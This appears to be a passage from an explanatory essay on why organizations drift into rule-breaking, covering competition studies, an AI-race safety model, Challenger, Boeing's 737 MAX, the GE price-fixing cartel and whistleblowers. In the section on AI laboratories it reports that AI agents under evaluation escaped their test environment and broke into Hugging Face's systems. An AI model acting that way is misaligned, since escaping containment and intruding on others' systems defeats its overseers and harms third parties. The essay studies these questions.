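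The market also fits Shleifer's argument unusually well. Customers want the violation, it harms strangers who breathe the air, and garages can't compete on price. Punishment was rare. In 2010, New York's motor-vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 audits, and the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Carmakers also cheated more where competition was fiercer, according to a study by Chopra and co-authors described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. The study used emissions data that, unlike laboratory tests, Volkswagen's software could not distort. It measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead. Car buyers don't ask for a violation, as a garage's customers might, and usually can't see it, but they may prefer the car that results. Audi's software,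 for example, spared customers a smaller boot and more frequent servicing. However, high emissions alone do not show that anyone at a carmaker meant to break a rule.

### When competition discourages violations

Across a wider range of industries and offences, competition seems to be associated with fewer violations. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Product Market Threats Discipline Corporate Misconduct?* that firms facing greater competitive threats are less likely to commit violations and that they pay lower penalties.

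Chen and colleagues studied 8,427 American companies from 2000 to 2018, using penalty data from Violation Tracker. To measure competition, they compared the words each company used to describe its products in its annual report with the changes in its rivals' descriptions. If rivals start using words that the company already uses, they are probably moving into its market. The researchers divided the yearly observations into three groups by level of competition. Companies had at least one violation in 17 percent of the observations in the group facing the least competition, compared with 7.4 percent in the group facing the most.

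The companies that broke rules were also larger and owned more buildings and equipment, which gives inspectors more to find. After the researchers adjusted for size, physical assets, profitability and industry, a one-standard-deviation increase in competition was still associated with penalties roughly 30 percent lower. They also studied 36 large cuts in import tariffs, which exposed manufacturers to more foreign competition for reasons outside any single firm's control. Over the next three years, penalties at the affected firms fell by nearly a fifth relative to other firms.

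Chen and colleagues treat these results as associations and make no strong claim about cause. Manufacturers facing more imports may also close factories, leaving them with fewer workplaces where they could break safety rules, the most common violation in the data.

They argue that competition deters violations by making exposure more expensive, which in Becker's terms raises F, the penalty. Customers and employees who learn of a violation can leave more easily if they have somewhere else to go. Sales growth was indeed weaker after a violation, especially in competitive markets, where share prices also fell further when a violation became public.

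These findings are compatible with the results from New York. A driver is pleased to get an undeserved pass, whereas a shopper who reads that a company endangered its workers may buy elsewhere. In both cases, competition makes the firm more responsive to its customers. Competition should therefore encourage violations that customers want or can't detect, and discourage those they would notice and punish. The risk to a firm's reputation also deters well-hidden violations much less than visible ones. Chen and colleagues counted only violations that had led to penalties.

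Some economic theory also challenges Shleifer's conclusion. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) examine the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will". In their model, intense competition does not weaken the ethics of profitable suppliers who judge actions by their consequences, but it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits, presumably because they have less profit to give up.

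### Rivals who report each other and rivals who collude

A compliant firm that is losing customers to a violator can also report the violator. Bennett and colleagues advise firms to watch their competitors for this reason when government monitoring is weak. Firms seem willing to expose one another. *Negative peer disclosure* (Cao, Fang and Lei, 2021) found that some companies use social media to publicize bad news about others in their industry, more often when they compete closely. Over two days, the share price of the company spreading the news rose 1.6 to 1.7 percent more than the market and its industry.

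Not all bad news about a rival concerns lawbreaking, and a firm can report only what it knows. A garage owner may guess why a competitor across the street passes so many old cars, but a violation inside a rival's laboratory is much harder to observe. People who take part in a violation usually keep quiet. Shleifer notes that when a bribe reduces an importer's tariff, both the importer and the official gain, so neither has a reason to go to the police. A firm that is breaking the same rule will also hesitate to invite an investigation of its industry.

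Cartels complicate any theory that blames violations on competition. The makers of heavy electrical equipment, for instance, fixed prices to escape competition. Firms can reach such agreements more easily when there are few of them, so a government that limits the number of competitors to discourage other violations may encourage price fixing.

Firms can also collude on how they respond to a regulation. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen agreed to limit the size of the tanks that hold the urea solution for cleaning diesel exhaust. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, calculate that the average tank held 16 litres, 13 litres less than a car needed to meet the European emission standard. In July 2021 the companies settled with the European Commission for a total of €875 million. According to Alé-Chilet and colleagues, this was the Commission's first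 decision against a cartel for cooperating on technical development. The Commission's case concerned competition law, but the economists used road tests and engineering estimates to conclude that the cars also broke the emission standard.

The agreement is puzzling because larger tanks cost more and take up boot space, so each carmaker would gain customers if its rivals fitted them. Alé-Chilet and colleagues reason that the companies must have expected smaller penalties if they violated the standard together. Regulators may hesitate to punish several major manufacturers at once, and the public may blame each of them less. A small tank also looks less suspicious when other cars have one, and a rival with small tanks is unlikely to complain. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that acting together reduced the three companies' expected penalties by at least €150 million to €571 million, depending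 on what the companies would have done without the agreement. In the published version, they put the net loss to society, mostly from extra pollution, at €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion.

The expected penalty in the two-firm game may therefore also depend on what the rival does. Suppose it is $5 million for a firm that breaks the rule alone but $2 million for each firm if both do. A firm that breaks the rule alone then earns $7 million, less than the $10 million it would earn by obeying. If both break it, each earns $5 million, more than the $3 million a firm would earn by obeying alone. An industry will therefore find it easier to keep complying, but harder to start again once it has stopped. Alé-Chilet and colleagues propose that competition authorities punish the agreement itself, which adds a penalty that firms can't reduce by acting together.

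### A race to build AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) applies the argument from competition to AI. In its model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions.

Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't care which team succeeds, while teams with an enmity of 1 consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

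Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change given what the others are doing. Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

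s = μ / (e × n),

and the teams choose complete safety if this figure is 1 or more. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. It rises with μ, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

Knowledge of capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones cut precautions to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its margin over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, so winning would be worth only s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e measures how much less the second team values a rival's win than its own. The two are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose more safety than that, the second team would do better by overtaking it,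 so a leader with a narrow margin takes few precautions.

The table shows the risk of disaster that their formulas give when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| Number of teams | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity reduces the risk from 67 to 44 percent for five teams that know only their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. They also suggest reducing the number of teams through mergers. The general pattern has exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When both μ and enmity are low, making all capabilities public can be safer than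 having each team know only its own.

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The model also has only one winner, and the other teams have nothing to sell. That exaggerates the pressure in a market where several companies can offer similar products, as AI developers do now.

The model includes no laws, so teams that skimp on precautions have no violations to hide from an inspector or report about each other. A legal minimum level of safety would deter them from skimping only if the expected penalty exceeded the value of a better chance of winning. With a prize as large as the model assumes, the fine might have to exceed the firm's assets. If a regulator discovered the violation during the race, stopping the team could be a stronger deterrent than a fine, because the team would lose the advantage it broke the rule to get.

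Knowing more about rivals is dangerous in the race because a team learns how capable they are, and so how much safety it would have to sacrifice to beat them. The remedy for an assurance game only requires firms to see that their rivals are obeying the rule, which makes them behave better themselves. An inspector could confirm that every developer was within a legal limit without revealing how good anyone's models were.

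## Normalization of deviance and its limits as an explanation

The teams in the race model know how much safety they are giving up. Diane Vaughan, who had earlier studied the Ohio pharmacy chain that forged claims, examined how NASA staff took growing risks for years and judged each one acceptable. NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan called the process that led to the accident the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from a standard because nothing bad has followed.

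Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct". The accident had first looked like the work of amoral calculators, because NASA needed the income from frequent flights, engineers had warned against launching, and managers had apparently broken rules to go ahead. Vaughan tested this account against interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractor.

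### The O-ring record

Vaughan found a cycle in how engineers came to accept risk. When an anomaly occurs that the designers did not predict, engineers first treat it as a heightened risk. They then analyse it, find a cause and declare it acceptable. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm the analysis. When a worse anomaly appears, they compare it with what they have already accepted instead of with the original standard.

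Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the secondary ring backing up the primary, and a layer of putty shielded both from the burning fuel. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how that expectation changed.

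In a 1977 test, before the first flight, engineers filled a steel case with water at high pressure. The joint should have closed according to calculations, but it opened slightly and loosened the seal. Thiokol didn't think this mattered much. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a new one. He then drafted two memos of protest, which a branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to either.

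In November 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with a primary O-ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later, Marshall accepted that the secondary O-ring might not seal once the joint had opened. NASA required a backup seal, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers involved still believed the backup would nearly always work.

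After a February 1984 flight damaged rings in two joints, Thiokol argued that a jet of hot gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and that a ring had still sealed in the laboratory after losing 0.095 inches. This margin of about 5 percent became the grounds for accepting damage that the design had never allowed for.

The engineers' own tests also caused some of the damage. Technicians checked the seals by forcing air into the joint, and higher pressure blew more holes in the putty. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged nozzle seals rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. Thiokol and NASA knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure because it gave a more reliable test.

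In January 1985, on the coldest launch yet, gas got past the primary ring in two of the joints between segments. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". In June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and only the secondary ring, which had also eroded, had held back the gas.

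Marshall responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was fixed or flying with it was justified. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then waived the constraint for every later flight, including six before Challenger. In December 1985 Thiokol asked to close the problem in the tracking system, although nobody had solved it. When asked why, a Thiokol manager told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger flew, the system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was an error.

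On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting. The people on the conference call looked only at the temperatures of flights that had suffered damage, and saw no pattern. The full record showed damage to the joints between segments on all four launches at 63 °F (17 °C) or below, and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Challenger's joints were at about 31 °F. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers during a private break in the call, and NASA accepted the new recommendation.

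### Production pressure and structural secrecy

The cycle does not explain why nobody broke it in nine years. Vaughan attributes this partly to production pressure, the demand to keep to schedule and budget, which discourages people from proposing to stop work. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would fly often and largely pay for itself. In Vaughan's account, this pressure affected engineers as well as managers, mostly without anyone weighing safety against money, and halting flights for long tests didn't seem like a reasonable option. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before expensive preparations began at midnight. They sent their charts without checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors that weakened the case for waiting.

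The rest of the explanation is structural secrecy, the way an organization's structure and its relations with regulators keep people from understanding what happens elsewhere in it, even when nobody hides anything. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers depended on summaries from the engineers responsible for each one and could question only what those engineers presented. The final conference call linked three sites by telephone, without video. When Thiokol's managers came back from their break, nobody at the other sites knew that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at those sites had expected a cancellation. The Presidential Commission also noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative.

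Vaughan found that the managers followed NASA's rules. The reviews and waivers were official procedures, and completing them reassured people that their judgments were sound. By Vaughan's account, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call before the Challenger launch expecting further damage to the O-rings but no catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe had kept quiet, in line with NASA's customs about who could speak.

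The Commission found that Marshall violated NASA's problem-reporting requirements by not telling the next level of management about the launch constraint. Vaughan holds that the conduct the Commission considered violations followed NASA's procedures. Even if the Commission was right, not reporting the constraint doesn't show that anyone intended to deceive.

Belief that the boosters were safe was less widespread than the official position suggests. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned a vice president in writing that a failed joint could cause "loss of human life". A colleague, Robert Ebeling, thought Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, but he told only others on the team working on the problem. Normalization describes what the group agreed to act on better than what each member privately thought.

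### From drift to deliberate violation

The Challenger case cannot by itself explain deliberate violations, because the people involved believed they were following the rules. It does explain why deterrence sometimes fails. An engineer who sees a decision as routine never compares the gain with the expected penalty. Vaughan adds that punishing the person responsible leaves the next person in the job under the same pressures.

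Vaughan nevertheless suspects that normalization helps people break laws knowingly. The example is again the executives who fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment and, on Vaughan's reading, saw this as the normal way to do business in their industry. This is a different state of mind from NASA's. The engineers had stopped seeing a departure from the standard, whereas the executives saw the law perfectly well and no longer thought that breaking it was unusual. The evidence is also weaker, since executives who have been caught have every reason to tell a researcher that everyone did it. (How such practices pass to newcomers is part of the next section.)

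Drift could lead to a deliberate violation in at least two ways. First, repeated exceptions make the next step feel minor, even when it is the first to break a rule. After years of shortcuts, some of Daihatsu's testers no longer clearly understood that their methods were forbidden, and such people might falsify a report without feeling that they had done something wrong. Second, past departures leave the firm with something to hide. Once Volkswagen had sold cars with cheating software, honest answers about a new model would have exposed the cheating in the old ones.

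These explanations predict different evidence. If people work up to a serious violation in small steps, those who commit it should have a history of lesser breaches. If they commit it to hide earlier departures from the rules, they should be lying about those departures.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. The case involves both a design that changed step by step and an alleged deception of the regulator, and proving one would not prove the other.

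Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, recount how Boeing designed the 737 MAX. When its rival Airbus announced a more efficient A320, Boeing chose to put larger engines on the existing 737, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. It also wanted regulators to certify the aircraft as a variant of the old model so that airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upward.

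MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more authority over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, so one faulty part could trigger it. Each change was assessed as acceptable. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down in response to false readings, and the pilots could not override it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had left much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. When FAA engineers raised concerns about the certification, their managers overruled them. This closely resembles the O-ring record, and all of it could have happened without anyone lying.

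According to the Fifth Circuit's ruling in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Department of Justice charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility the same day, in an agreement that put the prosecution on hold. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot and the only employee to stand trial. The finding that the deception was deliberate therefore rests mainly on an admission that Boeing made to avoid a trial.

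If the charge was accurate, it fits fairly well with the idea of a past that needs hiding. The employees misled the FAA about changes made as the design drifted, and they would have had much less to conceal with the original, limited MCAS. But they probably concealed the changes for the same commercial reason that had shaped the aircraft from the start, which was to keep pilot training cheap. That motive is closer to strain than to embarrassment about earlier exceptions.

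There is little sign that small steps led to the lie. The successive changes to MCAS were engineering judgments, and the charge contains no evidence that the two employees had grown used to lesser deceptions. The people who expanded the system were also not necessarily the people who dealt with the FAA about it, since in a large company one group can gradually depart from standards while another lies about the result.

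The prosecution ended without a conviction. The Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, gives the sequence. In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the court rejected the terms in December 2024. A new agreement followed in May 2025, under which prosecutors dropped the case. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures (Fortune, 2025), and could choose its own compliance consultant.

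Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He held that he had no authority to refuse, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026, and two weeks later they asked the full court to review that decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). Civil claims have continued separately. A federal jury awarded $29 million to relatives of a United Nations engineer who died in Ethiopia (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

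### The argument about AI laboratories

Barkett and colleagues argue in a September 2026 paper that companies developing AI are drifting as NASA and Boeing did. They draw four mechanisms from Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and look for each in AI development.

| Mechanism | In the earlier disasters | In AI development, according to Barkett and colleagues |
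|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Those urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety tests look like delays |
| False assurance from prior success | Each safe flight made the next approval easier | Good test scores and trouble-free releases count as proof of safety |
| Structural secrecy | Warnings did not reach people who could act on them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on a release |
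| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the FAA's safety analysis | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety policies |

Their evidence for the last row is the strongest, because the policies and their authorship are public. For structural secrecy, they rely largely on safety researchers who left AI companies and criticized them publicly, including Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI. Several of these accounts describe standards slipping as successive releases caused no visible harm, as Vaughan's theory predicts, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of the staff.

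Barkett and colleagues also cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was serious, but it does not show that OpenAI's staff had come to accept smaller escapes beforehand, which is what normalization would mean.

The rest of the argument about AI companies is by analogy. Vaughan traced a single shuttle booster joint through nine years of internal records, and nobody has published anything comparable from inside an AI company. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot offer a smoking gun" and that the same facts could describe companies learning under difficult conditions. They also concede that AI developers discuss these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did, and that an O-ring's erosion is much easier to measure than a model's flaws.

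Barkett and colleagues propose, but have not carried out, a test to tell drift from learning. Companies regularly revise their published safety policies. These revisions should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, and moves by competitors if its standards are eroding. This is a good test because the revisions are public and dated.

A more general objection, which also applies to Vaughan's work, is that researchers choose these cases because they ended in disaster and then look back for warnings, which a large organization's files nearly always contain. If 500 organizations let their standards drift and ten of them suffered a disaster, every investigation of those disasters would find drift, yet 98 percent of the drifting organizations would have avoided disaster. Every part of the shuttle needed an official finding that its risk was acceptable, and the accident reports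 can't show how many other findings were just as doubtful but never led to an accident.

Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in industries from oil to healthcare, but most of those researchers were looking for drift. Vaughan later studied American air traffic control, describing it as a "negative case" because the system mostly works (Vaughan, 2024). Such comparisons can show which practices keep standards in place, but one success cannot show how often drift ends in failure.

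NASA and Thiokol calculated a maximum for O-ring erosion, saw a ring exceed it, and kept flying with a new explanation. A precise limit gives no protection when the people bound by it can revise it. An AI developer could not revise a statutory limit on training compute, but it might change how it counts. It could leave out abandoned runs one year and the compute used to generate training data the next. If no regulator objected, its staff might honestly believe that a run over the limit was under it. Once someone with authority recalculated the total, continuing to use the old count would no longer be a mistake, and by then the company would also have earlier reports to defend.

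## How managers and staff come to order, obey and justify a violation

A firm that discovers it has drifted past a legal limit can still stop and report what happened. If it carries on, several people usually have to cooperate. At Volkswagen, engineers wrote the cheating software, managers approved it and other staff certified the cars.

Senior managers set a demand, such as a profit target or a launch date, and need not mention the law. People closer to the work, such as engineers, find an unlawful way to meet it. Other managers, often those in between, could find out what is happening but avoid asking. Everyone then has a partial excuse, because the executive asked only for results, the engineer only did what the job required, and the manager between them never heard the details.

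Avoiding the question does not always protect that manager. Under the legal doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat people as if they knew a fact when they deliberately avoided learning it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court drew a two-part test from criminal law. The person must believe that the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who expects test data to reveal a violation, and tells an engineer to leave the data out of a report for that reason, meets both parts. A manager who suspects nothing out of carelessness does not meet either part.

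### The heavy electrical equipment cartel

In February 1961, a federal judge in Philadelphia sentenced executives of General Electric (GE), Westinghouse and other manufacturers for fixing the prices of transformers, switchgear, turbines and similar equipment. According to TIME's *Corporations*, the companies had rigged sales worth about $7 billion over seven years. Their marketing staff met secretly and agreed how to divide contracts. *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (Wise, 2024) describes an elaborate code that set each company's bid so that the chosen one would win. The conspirators sometimes misread the code, and the arrangement repeatedly collapsed into price wars.

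GE had a written rule, Policy 20.5, that forbade employees to meet competitors to fix prices, and managers signed statements about it. One manager testified that he had signed three or four by 1960, but he went on fixing prices, as The New York Review of Books recounts.

Some managers also let their staff know that the policy was only for show. Robert Paxton, who later became GE's president, told a Senate committee that when he instructed his sales managers in 1948 to have no dealings with competitors, one of them, Bill Ginn, replied, "I didn't see you wink." A wink meant that the listener could ignore the policy. Paxton had received one as a young engineer in 1935, and his predecessor had regularly winked at Ginn. By his own account, Ginn tried to pass on the policy in earnest when he took over the turbine department in 1954, but several of his subordinates kept meeting competitors.

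It is still unclear how much GE's leaders knew. The company blamed middle-ranking staff. Former employees fired after their convictions swore that Paxton had encouraged the conspiracy and that the chairman, Ralph Cordiner, at least knew about it, according to TIME's *Government*. These witnesses had good reason to spread the blame. Prosecutors considered charging Cordiner but officially cleared him. Business Insider reports that the journalist John Brooks researched the case thoroughly and still could not tell whether the top executives knew, because people at GE communicated so badly.

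Whether a manager's silence counts as wilful blindness depends on what he suspects, as two stories about Cordiner, the chairman, show. Ginn testified that he had sat through a lecture on competition law without being asked whether he met competitors. If Cordiner suspected nothing, his silence was not wilful blindness. Another employee reportedly told Cordiner that unless he ordered the meetings to stop, "he would never hear anything about it". Accepting that offer would have been wilful blindness, because Cordiner would already have known enough to suspect a violation.

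Seven executives spent more than four weeks in jail, according to *Rigged Prices*, an April 1961 newspaper report in Papers Past. TIME reported that the judge gave 21 others suspended sentences and fined individuals between $1,000 and $12,500. He fined the 29 companies a total of $1.787 million, less than 0.03 percent of the sales they had rigged. Lawsuits cost far more than the fines. Electricity companies sued GE for about $1 billion, and GE negotiated the amount down to the low hundreds of millions. In April 1961, GE's shareholders re-elected Cordiner to the board with 98 percent of the vote.

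### Justifications and how newcomers learn them

The lawyer for a Westinghouse vice president told the court that his client served his church and gave to charities for disabled children and cancer patients. Many people who break the law at work think of themselves as decent and need some way to reconcile that belief with their conduct.

In "Techniques of Neutralization" (1957), the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described how people justify breaking rules. They were writing about juvenile delinquents, who in their view accepted most of society's rules and felt guilty about breaking them. A delinquent could still break a rule by using a neutralization, a justification that suspends the rule for the occasion. Sykes and Matza listed five: the offender had no choice, nobody got hurt, the victim deserved it, the accusers are no better, or loyalty to friends came first. They argued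 that people use these justifications before the act as well as after it, so the justifications help make the offence possible.

Members of the electrical cartel used at least three of the five justifications. They said they had no choice, because orders rose and fell sharply and the industry had too many factories. They claimed they had not overcharged anyone and had only kept prices at the level they needed to stay in business. They also appealed to loyalty, arguing that stable prices let weaker rivals survive. Many insisted they had broken the letter of the law but not its spirit.

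Some of this may have been true. The economist Ralph Sultan studied the industry's prices and concluded that the conspiracy had barely changed them. But the claim that there was no choice is weak. In 1947, a veteran GE engineer, A. R. Smith, had proposed standardizing turbine designs and building machines for stock in slow years, which would have kept the factory busy lawfully. GE didn't adopt the plan, and Wise suggests that managers had too little patience for it because the company emphasized annual profits.

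A defendant's excuse is also poor evidence of what the defendant thought beforehand, but the codes and secret meetings show that the executives expected others to disapprove.

Justifications last longer when a whole group shares them. Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand describe how this happens in "The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations" (2003). On their account, someone in authority first commits or permits a corrupt act. If the act succeeds, it becomes part of the organization's routines, and people repeat it without making a new decision each time. Meanwhile, the group develops reasons why the practice is acceptable. Newcomers learn the routine and the reasons from colleagues they want to please. They often start with a small, seemingly harmless favour, and each later step differs only slightly from the last. By the time they understand the whole practice, they have taken part in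 it and have their own reasons to defend it.

Ashforth and Anand argue that these processes reinforce one another, so the practice can continue after the people who started it are gone. Price-fixing in the electrical industry began before GE was founded in 1892. Each generation of managers passed the wink on to the next, and newcomers learned from it which instructions to take seriously.

Survey evidence supports the idea that colleagues' behavior influences employees more than company rules do. Ewelt-Knauer, Schwering and Winkelmann (2020), in *Doing Good by Doing Bad*, asked German sales employees about breaking rules in ways that raised sales. Employees reported less of this where the company had clear rules against it, but the rules had less effect where colleagues or superiors broke them or expected others to. Pressure to perform had no detectable effect by itself, which counts somewhat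 against the strain explanation. The survey relied on self-reports, though, and employees who break rules may exaggerate how many colleagues do the same.

### Scenario experiments with managers

Testimony comes from people who have been caught. To study managers who mostly have not been caught, criminologists describe an offence to them and ask whether they would commit it. In *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing*, Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007) gave three such scenarios to 31 managers at a subsidiary of a large American consumer-goods company and 47 business students, many of whom were working managers. The 78 participants averaged 12 years of business experience.

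In each scenario, a manager called Lee fixes prices, offers a bribe or releases illegal emissions. The researchers randomly varied the circumstances, such as the company's finances, the money at stake, and what had happened to the last employee caught. In some versions, Lee acted on a supervisor's order. Respondents rated their chance of doing the same from 0 (no chance) to 10 (certain). They also rated how wrong the act was, how likely and serious legal punishment would be, and what they would lose if people found out but the authorities did not act.

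The average answer was 1.57, or roughly a 16 percent chance. But 60 percent of respondents admitted to at least a 10 percent chance that they would fix prices, 47 percent said the same about releasing the emissions, and 42 percent said the same about offering the bribe.

A supervisor's order made people more willing to offend, though the effect was modest and only just statistically significant. Moral judgment had a clearer effect. People who thought the act was unfair or socially unacceptable were less willing to offend, as were those who expected to lose their job or the respect of family and friends.

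People who saw a greater threat of legal punishment were also less willing to offend overall, but their moral judgments and the reactions they expected from others accounted for the whole effect. Among respondents who held the same views on both, those who saw a greater legal threat were slightly more willing to offend. Smith and colleagues conclude that the law deters managers mainly by marking conduct as wrong and shameful. The data also fit the reverse explanation, that people who find an act shameful assume the law punishes it heavily. The researchers assigned the supervisor's order at random, but they only measured beliefs about punishment and morality, so they can't show which belief came first.

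In a later study, *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) found a more direct role for punishment. They surveyed 161 people, 70 from two manufacturers and 91 from a commercial list of people who make environmental decisions. In one scenario, a manager ignores an order from the Environmental Protection Agency. In the other, a manager releases a toxic substance into a waterway at 200 percent above the permitted level. Respondents ruled out ignoring the order in 58 percent of cases and releasing the toxin in 82 percent.

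The analysis estimated how each factor changed the odds of being willing to offend, meaning the probability of being willing divided by that of being unwilling. Each additional unit on a scale of personal legal punishment cut these odds by 43 percent, and each additional unit on a scale of informal consequences, such as losing a job or colleagues' respect, cut them by 51 percent. A superior's request raised the odds by an estimated 83 percent, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

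Ethics training, hotlines, audits and the firing of an earlier offender had no detectable effect, although a study of this size could easily miss one. People who thought the offence would help their careers were more willing to commit it. They also seemed to care less about informal costs. When those costs rose from low to high, the predicted probability of being willing to offend fell from 31 to 6 percent for someone who expected no career benefit, but only from 47 to 30 percent for someone who expected a moderate one. (This difference fell just short of statistical significance.)

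In the published examples from both experiments, a manager who acts without an order tells an employee to commit the offence. This means the experiments compare obeying an order with giving one, so neither fully captures what it means to obey.

Stated intentions may also differ from behaviour. Respondents had no boss waiting for an answer and no bonus to lose, and some surely gave the answer that made them look good. Smith and colleagues reply that intentions often match behaviour in other research, including an experiment in which people who said they would offend were more likely to cheat. A larger problem may be that asking about the chance of arrest prompts a calculation that managers would not otherwise make. *Corporate-Crime Deterrence and Corporate-Control Policies* (Simpson, 1992) reports that 59 top and middle managers interviewed at three American manufacturers generally did not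 think in terms of deterrence when they faced ethical choices at work.

### Who refuses, and who reports

Jerry Page, an employee in GE's switchgear business, wrote to Cordiner in 1957 that the business was fixing prices. Page was right, but Page's managers persuaded Cordiner that the evidence had an innocent explanation and that Page had psychological problems, and Cordiner dropped the matter. The cartel continued for two more years, until the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity producer, complained about identical bids.

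People like Page are hard to study because most never become known. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, collected evidence for a proposed government office that would receive reports of violations by AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organization that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, but none is about AI. They spent one and a half to three hours on a typical case, reading interviews and news reports, and recorded a motive only when the evidence seemed clear.

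| Motive for reporting | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| A grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Money | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Social status | 1 | 19 | 10 |

At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported, mostly as mid-level employees or executives. Half, like Page, first reported inside the organization, but at least 83 percent had gone outside it by their final report. Between 57 and 67 percent faced retaliation, usually harassment or dismissal, and about half suffered career damage. (The ranges reflect cases with missing information.) Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 13 before they came forward, and at least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on their reports.

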